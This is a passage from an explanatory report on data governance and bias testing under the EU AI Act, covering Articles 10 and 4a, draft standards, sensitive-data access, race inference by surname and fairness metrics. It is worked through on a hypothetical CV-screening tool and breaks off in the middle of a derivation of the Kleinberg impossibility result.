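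Under Article 10(4), the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional characteristics of the setting where the system is meant to be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. For example, a two-year career break means something different in a country where most parents take long leave than in one where few do. Applicants' behaviour also changes over time, so a tool trained on CVs written before chatbots became common may wrongly score the polished prose of recent ones. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes what the provider says in sales material, so a provider that advertises a tool for employers across Europe needs data suited to that range of employers.

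VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, lists some of the records a provider should have, including descriptions of each dataset's origin and scope, labelling and cleaning procedures, and a version history. The table below matches the duties to the documents most likely to help and gives examples of evidence for the CV tool.

| Duty in Article 10 | Where a provider can find help | Evidence for the CV tool |
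|---|---|---|
| Design choices and assumptions, 10(2)(a) and (d) | prEN 18284 on dataset governance; ISO/IEC 5259-5 | Dated note on why ratings stand for performance, and who approved it |
| Collection and origin, 10(2)(b) | prEN 18284 on raw data; ISO/IEC 5259-4 | List of employers, dates and original purposes |
| Labelling and cleaning, 10(2)(c) | prEN 18284 on annotations; ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Instructions to labellers; log of deleted records by group |
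| Quantity, suitability and gaps, 10(2)(e) and (h) | prEN 18284 on planning; ISO/IEC 5259-3 | Counts by group and outcome; plan for finding more disabled applicants |
| Examination for bias, 10(2)(f) | prEN 18283 on assessing datasets; ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Results of data tests in the bias profile |
| Measures against bias, 10(2)(g) | prEN 18283 on reducing bias and its impact | Dataset versions before and after treatment; repeated output tests |
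| Relevance, representativeness, correctness and completeness, 10(3) | Metrics in prEN 18284 and ISO/IEC 5259-2; vocabulary in TR 18115 | Comparison with a stated reference population; error and missing-data rates by group |
| Fit to the setting, 10(4) | prEN 18284 on relevance | Breakdown by country, type of employer and year |

The provider needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to produce much of this evidence. TS 12791 gives the example of a credit model that does not use gender, where the developer can still keep gender as metadata alongside the records and use it only for testing. For sensitive characteristics, such as ethnic origin or health, the provider needs legal permission, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out.

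### How bias gets into the data

Researchers have sorted data bias into anywhere from two to 21 categories (Meding, 2025, *It's complicated*). A provider can find most problems without the longest list by asking who is in the data, who labelled the data, what they measure, what history they record, and whether the system itself influenced them.

The people in a dataset may differ from the people the tool will assess. TS 12791 distinguishes coverage bias, where the dataset represents the wrong population, from selection bias, where the collection method skews the sample. The CV tool has severe selection bias, because only people who got the job receive a performance rating. The provider can check by counting each group at every step. If women make up 40% of applicants, 30% of recruits and 24% of the records left after cleaning, both hiring and cleaning reduced their share, and the provider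 can investigate each.

A number can also measure different things in different groups. Years since graduation overstate the experience of someone who took three years of leave. Managers may rate part-time staff on total output instead of output per hour. To check the ratings, the provider could ask a few hundred people from each group to complete a work sample and have assessors score the samples without seeing names. If women and men with the same score tend to have different ratings, the ratings are suspect. For missing or corrupted content, TS 12791 requires measures that show whether it falls evenly across at-risk groups.

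Some datasets need people to label them, as when a provider pays recruiters to mark old CVs as suitable or unsuitable. TS 12791 warns against assuming that manual labels are of high quality, and suggests that several people label the same items so that the organisation can measure how far they agree. But agreement is weak evidence of fairness, since two recruiters with the same prejudice can agree on every label. Giving them pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or a career break would be a better test of fairness. If the provider buys its labels, TS 12791 requires the supplier to share the results of its quality checks, subject to legal limits. It also recommends that the supplier disclose where the labelling took place and the overall demographics of the workforce.

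Accurate data can still reflect past discrimination. Meding cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's distinction between biased training data and unequal ground truth. If managers underrated women's work, the ratings are wrong, and a work sample could expose the error. If managers gave women less lucrative clients, women's lower sales are real, but discrimination helped cause them. Checking the data for accuracy won't reveal this discrimination. The provider has to ask which earlier decisions shaped the outcome, and whether the gap is smaller where those decisions were different, for example in branches that assigned clients by rota.

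The last source of bias is the system itself. Article 10(2)(f) singles out cases where outputs influence "inputs for future operations". Once employers use the CV tool, they hire hardly anyone with a career break, so the next set of training data contains hardly anyone who had a break and did well. The provider can mark every record that the tool influenced and compare versions of the tool trained with and without those records. It can also ask employers to assess a small random share of applicants without the tool. Without such a sample, the tool's mistakes about rejected applicants may never show up in the data, however closely the provider monitors the system after release.

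### Measuring representativeness

TS 12791 defines representativeness as a qualitative assessment of how closely a dataset resembles the target population, but allows organisations to quantify it. It requires test data to be representative, and training data too unless the organisation uses an algorithm specifically designed to handle unrepresentative data.

The provider first needs to choose a reference population, and the choice can change whether a test set counts as representative. Suppose disabled people make up 10% of those qualified for a job but only 4% of those who apply, perhaps because many expect rejection. A test set in which 4% of applicants are disabled matches the people who apply but has too few disabled people to match those who are qualified. Applicants are the better reference for testing the CV tool because they are the people it will assess. The shortfall is still worth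 reporting to the employer, whose advertisements may be discouraging disabled people from applying.

Once the shares match, the provider has to check the examples within each group. TS 12791 suggests considering the ratio of positive to negative examples. The absolute numbers also matter when measuring an error rate. In the invented test set below, a tenth of the applicants in each group are qualified, according to a separate skills test.

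| Group | Share of expected applicants | Number in test set | Share of test set | Qualified | Qualified and passed by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled applicants | 4% | 80 | 4% | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Other applicants | 96% | 1,920 | 96% | 192 | 154 (80.2%) |

This test set is perfectly representative by group share, but it includes only eight qualified disabled applicants. The bias profile compares the share of qualified applicants in each group who pass, so one pass more or less among these eight changes their share by 12.5 points. The provider's tolerance is a gap of five points. With six passes the gap is 5.2 points, and with seven it is 7.3 points in the other direction. No number of passes would bring the gap within the tolerance, so the test provides no useful information about how the tool treats disabled people.

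A larger random sample would be expensive. At these rates, the provider would need about 25,000 CVs to include 100 qualified disabled applicants, and even 100 would leave a margin of error wider than five points. It makes more sense to seek out disabled applicants and add them to the test set. Enlarging the group does not distort its pass rate, which the provider calculates within the group, but it would distort figures for all applicants together, so the provider should calculate those from the original 2,000. Article 10(3) seems to allow this, since it lets a combination of datasets meet the requirements.

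The extra people should also differ from one another. TS 12791 requires measures of diversity within groups as well as between them. A provider that added a hundred wheelchair users who all applied to one bank would learn little about how the tool treats applicants whose mental illness left gaps in their CVs.

TS 12791 states that checks for selection and coverage bias cannot be exhaustive, because they depend on what the evaluator knows. Even a careful comparison can therefore miss a group. For example, an evaluator will compare the share of carers in the data with the share among applicants only if they think caring might matter.

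### Treating biased data

Collecting more data is the most direct treatment for a gap, but the new data can introduce further bias. Suppose the provider obtained extra CVs from a charity that trains disabled jobseekers. The tool might learn to recognise the charity's CV template rather than the applicants' abilities. TS 12791 requires organisations that combine datasets to determine whether doing so creates further risks of bias.

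Reweighting makes some existing records count for more during training and others for less. Meding cites work from 2012 by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders as an example of treating data before training. In their reweighting method, a record from group *g* with outcome *y* gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Here P(g) is the share of all records that come from the group, P(y) is the share with the outcome, and P(g, y) is the share with both. The numerator is the share that would have both if group and outcome were unrelated. A combination rarer than this gets a weight above one.

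Suppose the training data cover 500 women and 500 men, and 200 of the women and 300 of the men have good ratings. Women with good ratings make up 20% of the records. If sex and ratings were unrelated, these women would make up 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. Records of men with poor ratings also get 1.25, while those of women with poor ratings and men with good ones get about 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each sex has a good rating.

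Reweighting training data can remove the link between sex and ratings but barely change the decisions of a tool that relies on career breaks. Suppose 150 of 500 women and 50 of 500 men had career breaks, and only a fifth of the people with breaks in each group had good ratings. Before reweighting, 20% of people with a break had good ratings, compared with 57.5% of everyone else. After reweighting, the figures are about 23% and 56%. A tool that looked only at career breaks, and passed anyone with a better than even chance of a good rating, would reject 30% of the women and 10% of the men both before and after reweighting.

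The provider could remove career breaks from the data, but the start and end dates of each job would still reveal most of them. TS 12791 also recommends doing enough analysis before discarding a feature that correlates with a group at risk.

Reweighting also cannot make up for having too few people from a group in the data. If the training data contain five disabled recruits with good ratings, and each gets a weight of four, they count as twenty, but the tool still learns from only five CVs, with all their peculiarities. Copying the records, a simple form of up-sampling, has the same limitation.

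Relabelling changes the outcomes themselves. In the example, the provider could change 50 women's ratings from poor to good and 50 men's from good to poor, choosing the people closest to the borderline. Each sex would then have 250 good ratings. This is hard to defend if the provider has no evidence that those particular ratings were wrong, and changing them because of a person's sex could lead to a claim of direct discrimination. The provider would do better to ask new assessors to rate at least a sample of the work again without knowing whose it was. That takes longer, but it corrects errors rather than offsetting them with new ones.

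Whether these treatments reduce accuracy depends on why the groups differed. If women's ratings were accurate, a tool trained on reweighted or relabelled data will probably predict performance less well. If managers underrated women, the treated tool may predict real performance better but will seem worse when the provider checks it against the old ratings. A provider cannot tell from the ratings alone which is true, so before rejecting a treatment because it reduces accuracy too much, it should show that its measure of accuracy is sound.

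ISO/IEC TS 12791 warns that mitigation "can fail or worsen bias risks" and recommends monitoring its effectiveness. For the CV tool, that means rerunning the output tests after any mitigation, with the same tolerances. The provider should not change the outcomes in the test set unless it has evidence that they are wrong. If it also reweighted the test data until men and women had equal ratings, it would be testing the tool on a population that differs from the real applicants.

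## Getting data on protected characteristics

Every comparison in the CV tool's bias profile depends on knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Applicants usually give their names and work history, but not their ethnic origin, religion or disability status. Mittelstadt warns equality bodies that even if they obtain a system's predictions, they may be unable to compare groups because the provider never collected demographic data.

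The law is a further obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data. According to *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025), four of the six characteristics in the equality directives fall into these categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Sex and age do not, so the provider of the CV tool can compare older women with older men under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs an exception to compare disabled applicants with others.

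Explicit consent is one exception, but people must give it freely, and a jobseeker may not feel able to refuse a prospective employer. Van Bekkum concluded that valid consent is often impossible to obtain, and knew of no national law in Europe that offered an alternative.

### The permission in the AI Act

The AI Act created a new exception in Article 10(5), which, as first enacted in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council deleted that paragraph, moved the permission to a new Article 4a, and kept its six conditions. A provider must meet all six and also comply with the GDPR.

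| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What the provider of the CV tool might do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try synthetic CVs first and record what they could not show |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Store disability status under random codes, in a file that the training software cannot read |
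| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Name the two analysts who may open the file and log each time they do |
| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Give employers pass rates for each group, but never individual records |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date in advance and log the deletion |
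| (f) Reasons in the records that the GDPR requires | Explain why the test needed disability data and why other data would not do |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the original conditions into audit questions, such as whether the logs would reveal unauthorised viewing and whether an auditor could verify deletions. Condition (e) makes auditing harder because nobody can rerun a test once the provider has deleted the group labels. The provider should at least keep the counts behind each result, which identify no one if the groups are large enough.

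### Who may use it since the amendment

Article 10(5) applied only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may use the permission to find and correct the same kinds of bias that Article 10 covers, but Article 4a(2) does not require them to look for such bias.

In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the Dutch dating app Breeze was allowed, and required, to adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. But van Bekkum pointed out that dating apps are not high-risk, so the company could not have relied on Article 10(5) for the data it needed. It could now rely on Article 4a(2). An employer that uses the CV tool can also rely on that article to check who gets interviews.

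It is less clear whether the provider may use disability data to examine the tool's decisions. Van Bekkum read the original permission as covering biases in the training, validation and testing data, but not biases in the model or biases that arise in use. This reading rests on a reference to Article 10(2), which Article 4a(1) keeps and Article 4a(2) lacks. Taken literally, the provisions would let the employer use disability data to examine the tool's decisions but not the provider, even though prEN 18283 requires the provider to test outputs. That would be strange, and running the tool on the testing data is arguably part of examining those data for bias. Commission guidance could settle the question.

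The GDPR also requires a legal basis for processing any personal data. Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems, since Article 10 requires them to look for bias. Organisations using Article 4a(2) will struggle to rely on the same basis, because that paragraph creates no obligation. A private company would probably have to invoke its legitimate interests instead. People can object to processing on that basis, and if many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

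According to the amendment's recitals, the permission should apply from the Act's general date of application, so that providers can prepare. That date was 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the CV tool provider's duties begin.

### Why "strictly necessary" is hard to standardise

The Commission had proposed a looser test for the wider permission, requiring only that processing be "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities insisted on strict necessity, according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*, and the final text uses their wording.

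Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" using the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim effectively, and "strictly" means that the organisation must also define the aim and the measure precisely. For the CV tool, "comparing pass rates for qualified applicants with and without a disability" would be a much better purpose than "checking for bias", which is too vague. The provider should also use only a sample if that is enough, and keep the data only briefly, because the risk of a breach grows with time.

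In June 2025 the drafting group was not standardising the provision. Davenport said this was because the provision is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee had no earlier work to build on and lacked the specific knowledge. He asked how anyone could standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary".

The first reason is only partly convincing. Providers don't have to use the permission, but those that do must meet its conditions, and the amended Article 10(1) lists Article 4a(1) among the criteria for datasets. Several conditions, such as access logs and deletion, would also be easy to turn into requirements. The second reason is stronger, because whether disability data are strictly necessary depends on the system, the suspected bias and the alternatives. A standard could still require the provider to list the alternatives it considered,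 estimate how well each would detect a gap of the size it cares about, and choose the least intrusive one that works. If the final standard leaves out the conditions, providers will have no presumption of conformity with them.

### Asking, linking and sharing

The simplest way to get this data is to ask applicants on a separate form that recruiters never see. This suits ethnic origin, which the Court of Justice has said cannot be determined by a single criterion, although scholars disagree about whether to rely on self-description or fixed categories. The main weakness is that applicants may refuse to answer, and if those who most fear discrimination leave the form blank, the test results will not cover them.

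A national statistics office could instead link a list of applicants to official records and return only the pass rate for each group. This avoids refusals, but works only for characteristics that the state records. Published averages are a poor substitute. Van Bekkum discusses a Dutch education agency that selected students for fraud checks using their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Public figures on ethnicity by postcode would probably have been unrepresentative, because they describe all residents rather than students with grants. The auditors lacked sensitive data, so they tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect.

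A trusted third party, such as a university, could hold the group labels while the provider holds the tool's decisions, though condition (d) complicates this. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, but may not set up a data-sharing platform. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the draft permission did not allow data brokers to collect sensitive data for providers. Article 4a still covers only providers and deployers, so a third party needs its own legal grounds for holding the labels.

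### Encrypted and synthetic data

Encryption can reduce how much data the parties have to share. Suppose a university knows which applicants are disabled and the provider knows whom the tool passed. The university encrypts a 1 for each disabled applicant and a 0 for everyone else, using a scheme that lets the provider add the numbers without reading them. The provider adds up the encrypted numbers for the applicants who passed and returns the encrypted total. The university decrypts it and reports that, say, 60 disabled applicants passed. Neither party sees the other's data on individual applicants.

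The provider could still work out one person's data by requesting two totals that differ only by that person, so the university should limit the number of totals it decrypts and withhold very small ones. The method also works only if someone has already collected the labels. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* describes privacy-preserving approaches to bias analysis as understudied.

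Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Condition (a) requires the provider to consider them first, but they rarely remove the need for sensitive data. To generate realistic CVs of disabled applicants, the provider needs a representative sample of real ones, and van Bekkum expects providers to need the permission for that sample. Synthetic CVs also cannot reveal a pattern that the sample lacked. For example, if no CV in the sample had employment gaps caused by mental illness, the synthetic CVs would not have them either.

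### Inferring race from names and addresses

When organisations in the United States lack data on race, they often infer it. Colorado's test for insurers, for example, uses inferred race. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) traces to the Rand Corporation in 2009. It calculates the probability that a person with surname *s* who lives in place *g* belongs to race *r*:

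P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s), the share of people with the surname who belong to the race, comes from a US census table of 162,254 surnames. P(g | r) is the share of all people of that race who live in the place. Dividing by the sum of P(r | s) × P(g | r) over all races makes the probabilities total one.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Asian and half are White, and a district is home to 1% of all Asian people and 0.25% of all White people. Multiplying the surname and district shares gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for Asian people and 0.5 × 0.0025 = 0.00125 for White people. The probability that a person with that surname in that district is Asian is therefore 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00125), or 80%.

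The formula assumes that once a person's race is known, their address gives no further information about their surname, as *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) explains. The assumption fails if, for example, Asian Americans with Indian surnames and those with Vietnamese surnames tend to live in different districts.

*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports how often such predictions put US voters in the wrong group. The table shows the share of each group's members that the method assigned to another group.

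| Voters | Surname and address | With first name added | With first and middle names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.5% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Black | 29.1% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Hispanic | 30.3% | 28.2% | 25.2% |
| Asian | 36.2% | 29.2% | 22.8% |
| Other | 75.1% | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| All voters | 15.1% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

The overall error rate of 15% is low mainly because the method classifies White voters well. It misses almost a third of Black and Hispanic voters and more than a third of Asian voters.

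Errors also vary within groups. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) applied a version of the method that includes first names to more than 38 million voters in six states. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference came from women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with such a partner, the method correctly classified 10.9% using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one.

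European providers could not easily copy the method, because few European countries publish the ethnic make-up of people with each surname. Providers also cannot usefully infer disability from names. Inferring a sensitive characteristic would not avoid the GDPR, since the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special categories include data that indirectly reveal such a characteristic.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

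Suppose the CV tool passes 45% of applicants in group A and 35% in group B. The groups are the same size, and a random 20% of the group labels in each are wrong. Of the applicants labelled A, 80% belong to A and 20% to B, so their pass rate is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 35 = 43%. The pass rate for those labelled B is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 45 = 37%, so the measured gap is six percentage points when the true gap is ten.

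In general, if *a* is the share of A labels that are correct and *b* the share of B labels that are correct, then

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. With a tolerance of five points, a true gap of eight points would be measured as 4.8, and the tool would pass. A provider that knows the multiplier can divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap, but this also magnifies any random error in the measurement.

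The shrinkage is much worse for small groups. Suppose 900 applicants belong to A and 100 to B, again with 20% of each group mislabelled. The B label then covers 80 people from B and 180 from A, so only 31% of B labels are correct, compared with 97% of A labels. The ten-point gap appears as 2.8 points. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds this effect with inferred race, where misclassifying people from the large White group into minority categories shrinks the measured disparities.

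Labeling errors related to the outcome can bias the estimate in either direction. Take 1,000 applicants from each group, with the same pass rates as before, and suppose that everyone in group A is labeled correctly but 200 members of group B are labeled as A. If 60% of those 200 pass, the measured pass rates are 47.5% for A and 28.75% for B, a gap of almost 19 percentage points. If only 10% of them pass, the measured rates are about 39% for A and 41% for B, so group B seems to have a slight advantage.

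Such errors occur in practice. Citing work by Argyle and Barber, *STRATA* (2025) notes that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. If those applicants also have a better chance of passing, the measured gap will be too large. Dasanaike found errors in both directions. The usual methods nearly doubled the estimated difference in party support between Asian men and women, whereas in a study of turnout, the estimated difference more than tripled after correction.

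Dasanaike also derives the size of the bias when analysts weight each person by the probability of belonging to a group. Leaving aside women of other races whom the method assigns to the group, the error in the average for the group's women is

bias = m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ)δ / [m·aₘ + (1 − m)aₒ]

Here *m* is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race, aₘ is the average probability that the method gives these women of belonging to their own group, and aₒ is the same average for the group's other women. The other women's average outcome is higher by δ. For Asian women in the six states, *m* was 13.1%. If aₘ were 0.1, aₒ were 0.6, and the other women's pass rate were ten points higher, the estimated pass rate for all Asian women would be about 1.1 points too high.

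More data would not fix this. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that, in the simpler case where analysts assign each person to the most likely group, the estimate converges to the pass rate of the people assigned to a group as the sample grows, and this can differ from the pass rate of its actual members. A provider that relies on inference should therefore ask a random sample of people for their actual group and check whether errors in the inferred groups are related to the tool's decisions.

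### Privacy and the cost of not measuring

According to IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, critics of the exception argue that merely storing sensitive data threatens privacy and can lead to stigma, that organisations could abuse the exception, and that having the data does not guarantee a fair system. Presentation slides published by the French data protection authority, CNIL (2023), add that collection can have a "chilling effect" and that organisations may later find new uses for the data.

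The risk of re-use is the most serious of these objections, because an employer could use a list of disabled applicants to reject them. The conditions on re-use, access and deletion address this risk directly, but they depend on the organisation obeying them. The objection that data do not guarantee fairness is weaker, because a provider is more likely to correct a gap if it has measured it, even though it may still fail to do so.

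The two harms also differ in scale. If the CV tool assessed 50,000 disabled applicants a year and its pass rate for them was ten percentage points too low, 5,000 people a year would lose their chance of an interview. A test might need the disability status of a few thousand people for a few weeks. This difference seems a good reason to measure bias in hiring, preferably with labels that the provider never sees. The case for measuring is weaker when a system has minor consequences, or when a leak of the characteristic, such as sexual orientation, could endanger people.

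Providers also have a commercial reason to accept the privacy objection, since a company without group data has no unfavourable results to disclose. The draft standard prEN 18283 reduces this advantage because missing evidence counts against the provider.

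## Bias measures and why they conflict

Once a provider knows each applicant's group, it can compare a tool's results between groups in several ways, which often disagree. In this example, the applicants with blue and red shoes from earlier are groups A and B. Each group has 100 people, with 50 qualified in group A and 20 in group B. This time, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

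| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positives, FP) | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 45 | 72 |

These counts are enough to calculate the most common bias measures.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
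| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 45% | 24% |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate / highest selection rate | 1 | 0.53 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 89% | 67% |

The provider could truthfully report that the tool's error rates are the same in both groups, while a rejected applicant could truthfully complain that it selects people from group B about half as often.

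ISO/IEC TR 24027 gives formulas for comparing selection rates and error rates. It has no clause on comparing precision or calibration, though it suggests calculating precision for each group. TS 12791 refers readers to the formulas in TR 24027 and requires a documented reason for the choice of measure. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, shows that TS 12791 takes its bias terms, metrics and methods from TR 24027.

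### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Equal selection rates, which TR 24027 calls demographic parity, protect a group from exclusion regardless of its members' recorded qualifications. The impact ratio expresses the comparison of selection rates as a fraction. ISO/IEC TS 12791 mentions impact ratios once, as something developers can maximise during training, but does not define them.

The best-known limit on the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their guidelines on employee selection. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and under the guidelines a smaller gap can still matter, while a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. The tool above fails clearly, at 0.53. The CV tool from earlier sections, which passes 35% of women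 and 45% of men, fails narrowly at 0.78, although it would meet a tolerance of ten percentage points between the two rates.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the provider counts. In a loan example in TR 24027, a system rejects 20% of immigrants and 10% of other applicants. The ratio of approval rates is 80/90, or 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet immigrants are twice as likely to be rejected. A standard that sets a limit therefore has to specify the outcome and whether the limit applies to a ratio or a difference.

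Equalising selection rates crudely can harm qualified people. In the extreme case, a provider could equalise the rates by rejecting everyone. To raise the impact ratio to 0.8 without changing its decisions on group A, the tool would have to select 36 people from group B, at least 16 of them unqualified. It could instead reach 0.8 by cutting group A's selections from 45 to 30. If it made the cuts at random, only about 27 of the 50 qualified people in group A would be selected, down from 40.

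A system with equal approval rates can also have unequal error rates. Another system in TR 24027 approves 70% of immigrants and 70% of other applicants, but it rejects 19% of creditworthy immigrants and 7% of other creditworthy applicants.

### True and false positive rates

Comparing true positive rates would expose that problem. TR 24027 calls equal true positive rates equality of opportunity, equal false positive rates predictive equality, and the combination equalized odds. In symbols, equalized odds requires

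P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here Ŷ is the tool's decision, Y is the recorded outcome and G is the group.

Equal true positive rates protect qualified people from being overlooked because of their group. Equal false positive rates matter most when a positive result is a burden, such as a fraud investigation, because they prevent innocent people in one group from being suspected more often than innocent people in another. In hiring, a false positive mainly harms the employer, although it may also take a place from someone better qualified.

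Both measures can leave a group worse off overall. In the example, group B still gets 24 places and group A gets 45 when error rates are equal. If past discrimination explains why fewer people in group B are qualified, the tool passes on the effects of that discrimination.

### Precision and calibration

Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. Equal precision across groups protects the people selected from each group, because it gives an employer no reason to trust their selection less. In the example, a third of those selected from group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth of those selected from group A, so a recruiter might discount the tool's recommendations for group B.

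But a provider can equalise precision by being stricter with group B. If the tool selected only nine people from that group and eight were qualified, its precision would be 89%, the same as for group A, but it would reject 12 of the 20 qualified people in group B.

Calibration applies to tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. A score *s* is calibrated within each group if

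P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

For example, among people with a score of 0.8, 80% should be qualified in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version of this requirement, in which the share must be the same in both groups but need not equal the score.

Calibration lets recruiters read a score the same way for everyone, but it does not require the tool to distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. A tool that gave all 100 applicants in group B a score of 0.2 would be calibrated for that group, since 20 of them are qualified. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would reject all 100, including the 20 who are qualified.

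Calibration also does not guarantee equal precision. If the selected people in group A mostly score 0.9 and those in group B mostly score 0.6, precision will differ even though every score is accurate. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a way to turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal precision. If the scores are imperfectly calibrated, the remaining gap in precision is at most twice the largest calibration error, so errors of up to three percentage points would leave a gap of at most six.

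### Systems that predict a number

TS 12791 also covers regression, but the formulas it takes from TR 24027 are for classification. For regression, TR 24027 only refers readers to research papers. One of them, *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019), gives two definitions of fairness.

The first, statistical parity, requires predictions to be independent of the group. The whole distribution of predictions must be the same for each group, not just the average, so any cut-off selects the same share of each group. Statistical parity has the same advantages and risks as equal selection rates.

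The second, bounded group loss, limits the average error in every group:

E[loss(Y, f(X)) | G = g] ≤ ζ, for every group g

Here f(X) is the prediction, and ζ is the largest average error the provider accepts. Suppose a tool predicts job performance on a 100-point scale, with an average error of 6 points for group A and 9 for group B. If ζ is 8, the tool exceeds the limit for group B. The provider then has to collect more data on that group or find more informative features.

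This measure protects the group whose performance is hardest to predict. Unlike a rule requiring equal errors, it gives the provider no reason to make predictions worse for everyone else, as *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) also reports. But it ignores the direction of errors. A tool that overrates everyone in group A by five points and underrates everyone in group B by five makes errors of the same average size in both groups. A provider should therefore also report the average of f(X) − Y for each group, which would be +5 for A and −5 for B.

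### Where the conflict comes from

The conflict between precision and error rates follows from the definitions. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Chouldechova rearranges this relationship as

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

The first bracket equals 1 in group A, where *p* is 0.5, and 0.25 in group B, where *p* is 0.2. If both groups have the same error rates, the second bracket must therefore be four times as large in group B. It is 1/8 in group A and 1/2 in group B, which correspond to the precisions of 89% and 67%.

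Suppose the provider wants 89% precision in both groups and keeps the true positive rate at 80%. The formula gives a false positive rate for group B of 0.25 × 1/8 × 0.8, or 2.5%, so the tool could select only two unqualified people from group B instead of eight. Precision would be equal, but the false positive rate would be 10% for group A and 2.5% for group B, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.53 to 0.40.

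Selection rates conflict with error rates for a similar reason. When both groups have the same error rates,

difference in selection rates = (difference in p) × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the difference is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups have the same share of qualified people, or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

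### What the impossibility results prove

The modern debate began with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

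Chouldechova showed that the two findings were connected. She proved that if a tool has equal precision in two groups with different rates of reoffending, it cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. In her data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Her formula implies that, with equal precision, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

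Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. They considered three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group;
- people with a positive outcome, such as being qualified, have the same average score in both groups;
- people with a negative outcome also have the same average score in both groups.

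All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of positive outcomes. The result applies to scores produced by any method, including human judgement.

A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of qualified people and *y* that of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of qualified people, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

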